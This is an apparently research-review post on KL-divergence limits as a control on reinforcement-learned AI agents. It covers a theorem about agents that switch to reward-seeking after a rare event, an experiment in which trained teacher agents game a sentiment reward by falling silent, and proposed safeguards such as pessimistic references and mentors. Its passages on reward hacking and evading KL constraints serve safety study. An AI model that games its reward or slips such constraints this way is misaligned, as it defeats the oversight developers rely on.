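1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator. Build a longer program that behaves identically until an event E happens, then searches for a policy that earns a high reward and follows it.
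2. The longer program needs extra code to recognise E, to define the reward U and to state the level u at which the search may stop. It also needs a fixed amount of code, d, to join the parts. So it is at most c = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d bits longer, and its starting weight is at least 2⁻ᶜ times the original's.
3. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions. The data therefore favour neither, and the ratio of their weights stays the same.
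4. Every program on the list has a partner of this kind. When E happens for the first time, the partners together hold at least 2⁻ᶜ of the total weight.
5. The learned model therefore gives any sequence of later actions at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The log-ratio is at most c bits for every sequence, so its average is too.

An agent that follows the reward-seeking policy after E thus satisfies

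KL(agent ‖ learned model) ≤ K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d bits.

Program lengths are in bits, so the limit is too, and multiplying it by 0.69 converts it to nats. The published theorem instead divides the sum by log 2, which has no effect if the logarithm is base 2 but, if it is natural, gives a limit that is still valid but about twice as large as the proof requires.

The limit doesn't depend on the length of the run, because once the agent has begun to act like one of the switching programs, the learner raises their weight and predicts more of the same behavior. If the switch adds 120 bits of divergence, for instance, that averages 0.012 bits per step over 10,000 steps and 0.00012 over a million. Allowing less divergence doesn't rule out the switch either. KL divergence is convex, so an agent that switches in a tenth of its runs and otherwise copies the model has a divergence of at most 12 bits.

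The switching programs are the treacherous models from the previous section in a different role. An imitator that only samples from the learned model would almost never act on a hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻¹²⁰, but a reward-maximising agent looks for such hypotheses because they permit high reward, just as the saboteur picks out the reference operator's rare floods.

The agent can also choose when to depart from the learned model. It uses none of its budget while it copies the model, so it can wait for an unprecedented event that takes few bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that there is always another such event to come. As time passes, the description length of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. That event may be extremely far off, but the agent can use an earlier one, such as the arrival of a particular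 time step. Every new step is unprecedented, and specifying one of the first million takes no more than about 30 bits plus a constant.

How much the theorem implies for a real system depends mostly on K(U). K(U) is small if the goal is "maximise whatever number arrives on this channel", because that takes few bits to describe. But if the reward comes from a neural network with billions of parameters and the program has to contain that network, K(U) could be billions of bits. Nobody knows d for a real network, so a developer can't use the theorem to decide whether a budget of, say, 10 nats is safe.

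### The silent teacher

To look for the same effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference for the teacher. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply was, as scored by DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

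The usual fixed penalty per unit of divergence didn't work well. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, it ignored the penalty, and a penalty large enough to stop this also stopped the agent from learning anything. The researchers therefore gave the agent a fixed divergence budget for the whole conversation, 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. At each token, the agent chose what share of the remaining budget to use.

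The agents learned to say nothing. If the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, which gives a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many more of them fit into 256 tokens. With 20 nats of divergence, the agent could establish this pattern and also switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more rewards. With 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used almost all of the allowed divergence to move the conversation toward silence.

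Both agents accumulated most of their divergence in the first few turns. A silent teacher is improbable at the start of a conversation, but after several empty turns Mixtral predicts another one, so continuing adds almost no divergence. Similarly, in the theorem's proof, the switch adds most of the divergence and little is added afterwards.

If the divergence occurs at the start, a longer conversation should not weaken the effect. To test this, the researchers retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20 nats.

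GPT-3.5-turbo also compared pairs of transcripts and usually rated the one from the policy with the smaller budget as better. The margins of error were between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
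| The 10-nat and the 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues think the agents are further from real teachers than from Mixtral. If an agent makes an event certain while staying within 10 nats of the reference policy, the event has a reference probability of at least one in 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you." This seems right, but the figure assumes that the agent is always silent, and the 10-nat agent was silent only some of the time. An agent that was silent in half of its conversations could stay within 10 nats of real teachers even if they were silent in only one in two billion.

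In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, a commenter compared the result to adversarial images, in which an attacker changes a picture slightly to make a classifier misread it. In this comparison, the faulty reward model is the classifier, and the KL budget is the limit on how much the picture can change. The commenter suggested checking that conversations look normal in summary as well as token by token, and thought that a penalty for diverging from the true human policy would do this automatically.

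The experiment was small. The researchers ran three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward. The trainable policy was a single layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. More importantly, the experiment did not test one step of the argument. The theorem assumes that a nearly optimal policy has a short description *because* it is optimal, whereas silence is a simple pattern whatever the reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic and that both Mixtral and their training were too weak to show the full effect. They did observe that an agent can, with little divergence, redirect an imitator towards a simple behaviour that people would rarely show. They think this helps to explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

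### A reference that never exceeds the demonstrator

The problem arises because the learned model gives some probability to actions that the demonstrator would never take. The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to use the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the reference. Its probability for each action is the lowest that any model in its top set assigns. Write ν for this reference and μ for the demonstrator. As long as the demonstrator's true model is in the top set, ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action a. Then

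log [π(a)/ν(a)] ≥ log [π(a)/μ(a)],

and averaging over the agent's actions gives

KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ).

Any agent within b nats of the pessimistic reference is also within b nats of the demonstrator. It can't take any action the demonstrator would never take.

Suppose the top set at the dam holds two equally weighted models. One never opens the gate, and the other causes a flood in one run out of 1,000. An ordinary Bayesian learner averages them and gives a flood a probability of 0.0005, so an agent can make a flood certain with a divergence of about 11 bits. The pessimistic reference takes the lower probability, which is zero, so no finite limit on divergence would let the agent do this.

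A drawback of this protection is that the probabilities under the pessimistic reference add up to less than 1 whenever its models disagree. Suppose the next reply must be in style A or style B, and one model assigns probability 0.9 to A while another assigns 0.9 to B. The lower value is 0.1 for each style, for a total of 0.2. An agent that always answers then adds at least ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6 nats, to its divergence at that step, so a limit of 20 nats allows only 12 such steps. If the models disagree completely, every action makes the divergence infinite. The agent must therefore be able to decline to act, ideally by asking a person to answer in its place. The earlier work proved that these requests become rarer over time, though with the very large constants of the previous section.

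Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic reference. Training several models and using the lowest probability that any of them assigns may be a step towards one, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. No leading language model uses such a reference.

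They also accept that an agent tied to human behaviour may never reach the best superhuman performance. In the discussion, one commenter objected that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that people can judge results in more situations than they can judge methods. For instance, they can recognise that a patient has recovered from malaria even if they would never have thought of the treatment. The objection is strong for scientific work and weaker for jobs that people already do well enough.

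### Agreement among models, and help from mentors

Some related methods are easier to run. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines k models on the assumption that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it accepts nothing in R attempts, it gives no answer.

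Suppose k is 3 and s is 2. If one model gives a certain sentence a probability of one in ten and the other two give it one in a million, the algorithm accepts that sentence about once in every 33,000 times it is drawn. For any set of unsafe outputs, the probability of producing one is at most R times the average for the s safest models. If R is 20 and each safe model produces an unsafe output once in a million answers, the limit is 20 in a million. Unlike the pessimistic reference, this method requires only sampling from each model and calculating the probabilities of its outputs.

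The main difficulty is that the algorithm is more likely to give no answer when the models overlap less. Let Z be the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to each output. The algorithm gives no answer with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ, which is 12% if Z is 0.1 and R is 20. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that their limit applies to one prompt at a time, so leaks of information can add up over many prompts. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects to the frequent refusals and proposes a version that always answers. This version tries to identify models that are unsafe for a given task and exclude them from the decision, assuming that safe models outnumber unsafe ones.

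The agent in Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) maximises expected reward nearly all the time instead of staying close to what a person would do, but a human or AI mentor takes over in unfamiliar situations. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward as low as −L is possible. After a long series of good rewards, it considers −L unlikely as long as nothing changes. An unprecedented event makes the future uncertain again and lowers the agent's estimate of future reward. When the estimate reaches −1, the mentor chooses the action. If L is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L from then on is enough for the mentor to take over, even if the agent would otherwise receive the best possible reward.

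The agent thus relies on the same property of Solomonoff-style learners that causes the trouble in the 2024 theorem, which is that they remain uncertain about what follows an unprecedented event. In that theorem, the learner can't rule out that the demonstrator will start maximising reward after such an event, and the agent exploits this. In the new design, the agent is uncertain about its own rewards, which makes it cautious. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that no event with a short computable description happens for the first time through the agent's own choice, unless a mentor has already caused it. They also prove that the agent learns to do at least as well as its best mentor at almost all times. The learner is still uncomputable, and the safety result doesn't cover harms that take a long description or repeat something a mentor has done.

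Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for a more conventional learner in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their agent asks a mentor for help and applies the answers to similar situations. They prove that both its losses and its questions become negligible per step over time, even when some mistakes are permanent.

### KL penalties in current training

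Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were reinforcement learners held close to a purely predictive base model by a KL penalty. By 2026, some published methods no longer fit this description.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalty as a typical part of training on human preferences. The reference is often a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, rather than the base model. For reasoning tasks, the dominant algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each answer against other answers to the same question. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the original GRPO objective and popular training software such as verl use KL(policy ‖ reference), the direction that matters for safety, by default.

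However, the penalty can be very weak. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a KL coefficient of 0.001 for one 32-billion-parameter model. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty applies to the whole answer, going from always wrong to always right yields a net gain as long as it adds less than 1,000 nats of divergence. The 20 nats that silenced the teacher would incur a penalty of 0.02.

Other developers leave the penalty out because they consider it too conservative or because they lack the memory for a reference model. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for science and mathematics questions that was trained without the penalty because the policy and the reference model didn't both fit in memory on the developers' two graphics processors.

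Developers who keep the penalty mostly want stable training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when rewards were sparse, and its errors increased as training went on. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that training on slightly outdated answers was unstable without the term, and that some ways of adding it kept training stable. Developers estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, and a poor estimate can do harm. One common estimator caused partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength tested when the researchers subtracted it from the reward. DeepSeek also traced instability to this estimator in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

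*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists preventing reward hacking as another motive for the penalty, alongside stability and fluency. In a reply to the forum question *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, one commenter doubts that the penalty does much to prevent it. The commenter expects the penalty to keep sentences natural without restraining long-term plans, so a model could write beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking.

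Even where a penalty exists, the reference may change during training. In the DeepSeek run, the developers replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also updates its reference periodically and describes this as standard practice. In *Target Policy Optimization*, where the models start from scratch, the reference is the recent policy that generated the training data.

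A moving reference limits how much a policy changes at each stage, but not how far it ends up from the original. Suppose three stages of training raise the probability of a flood from 0.1% to 1%, then to 10%, then to 50%. These changes require divergences of at least 0.014, 0.14 and 0.51 nats from the previous stage, or 0.67 in total. But the final policy is at least 2.8 nats from the original, about four times that total. This is possible because the triangle inequality fails here too.
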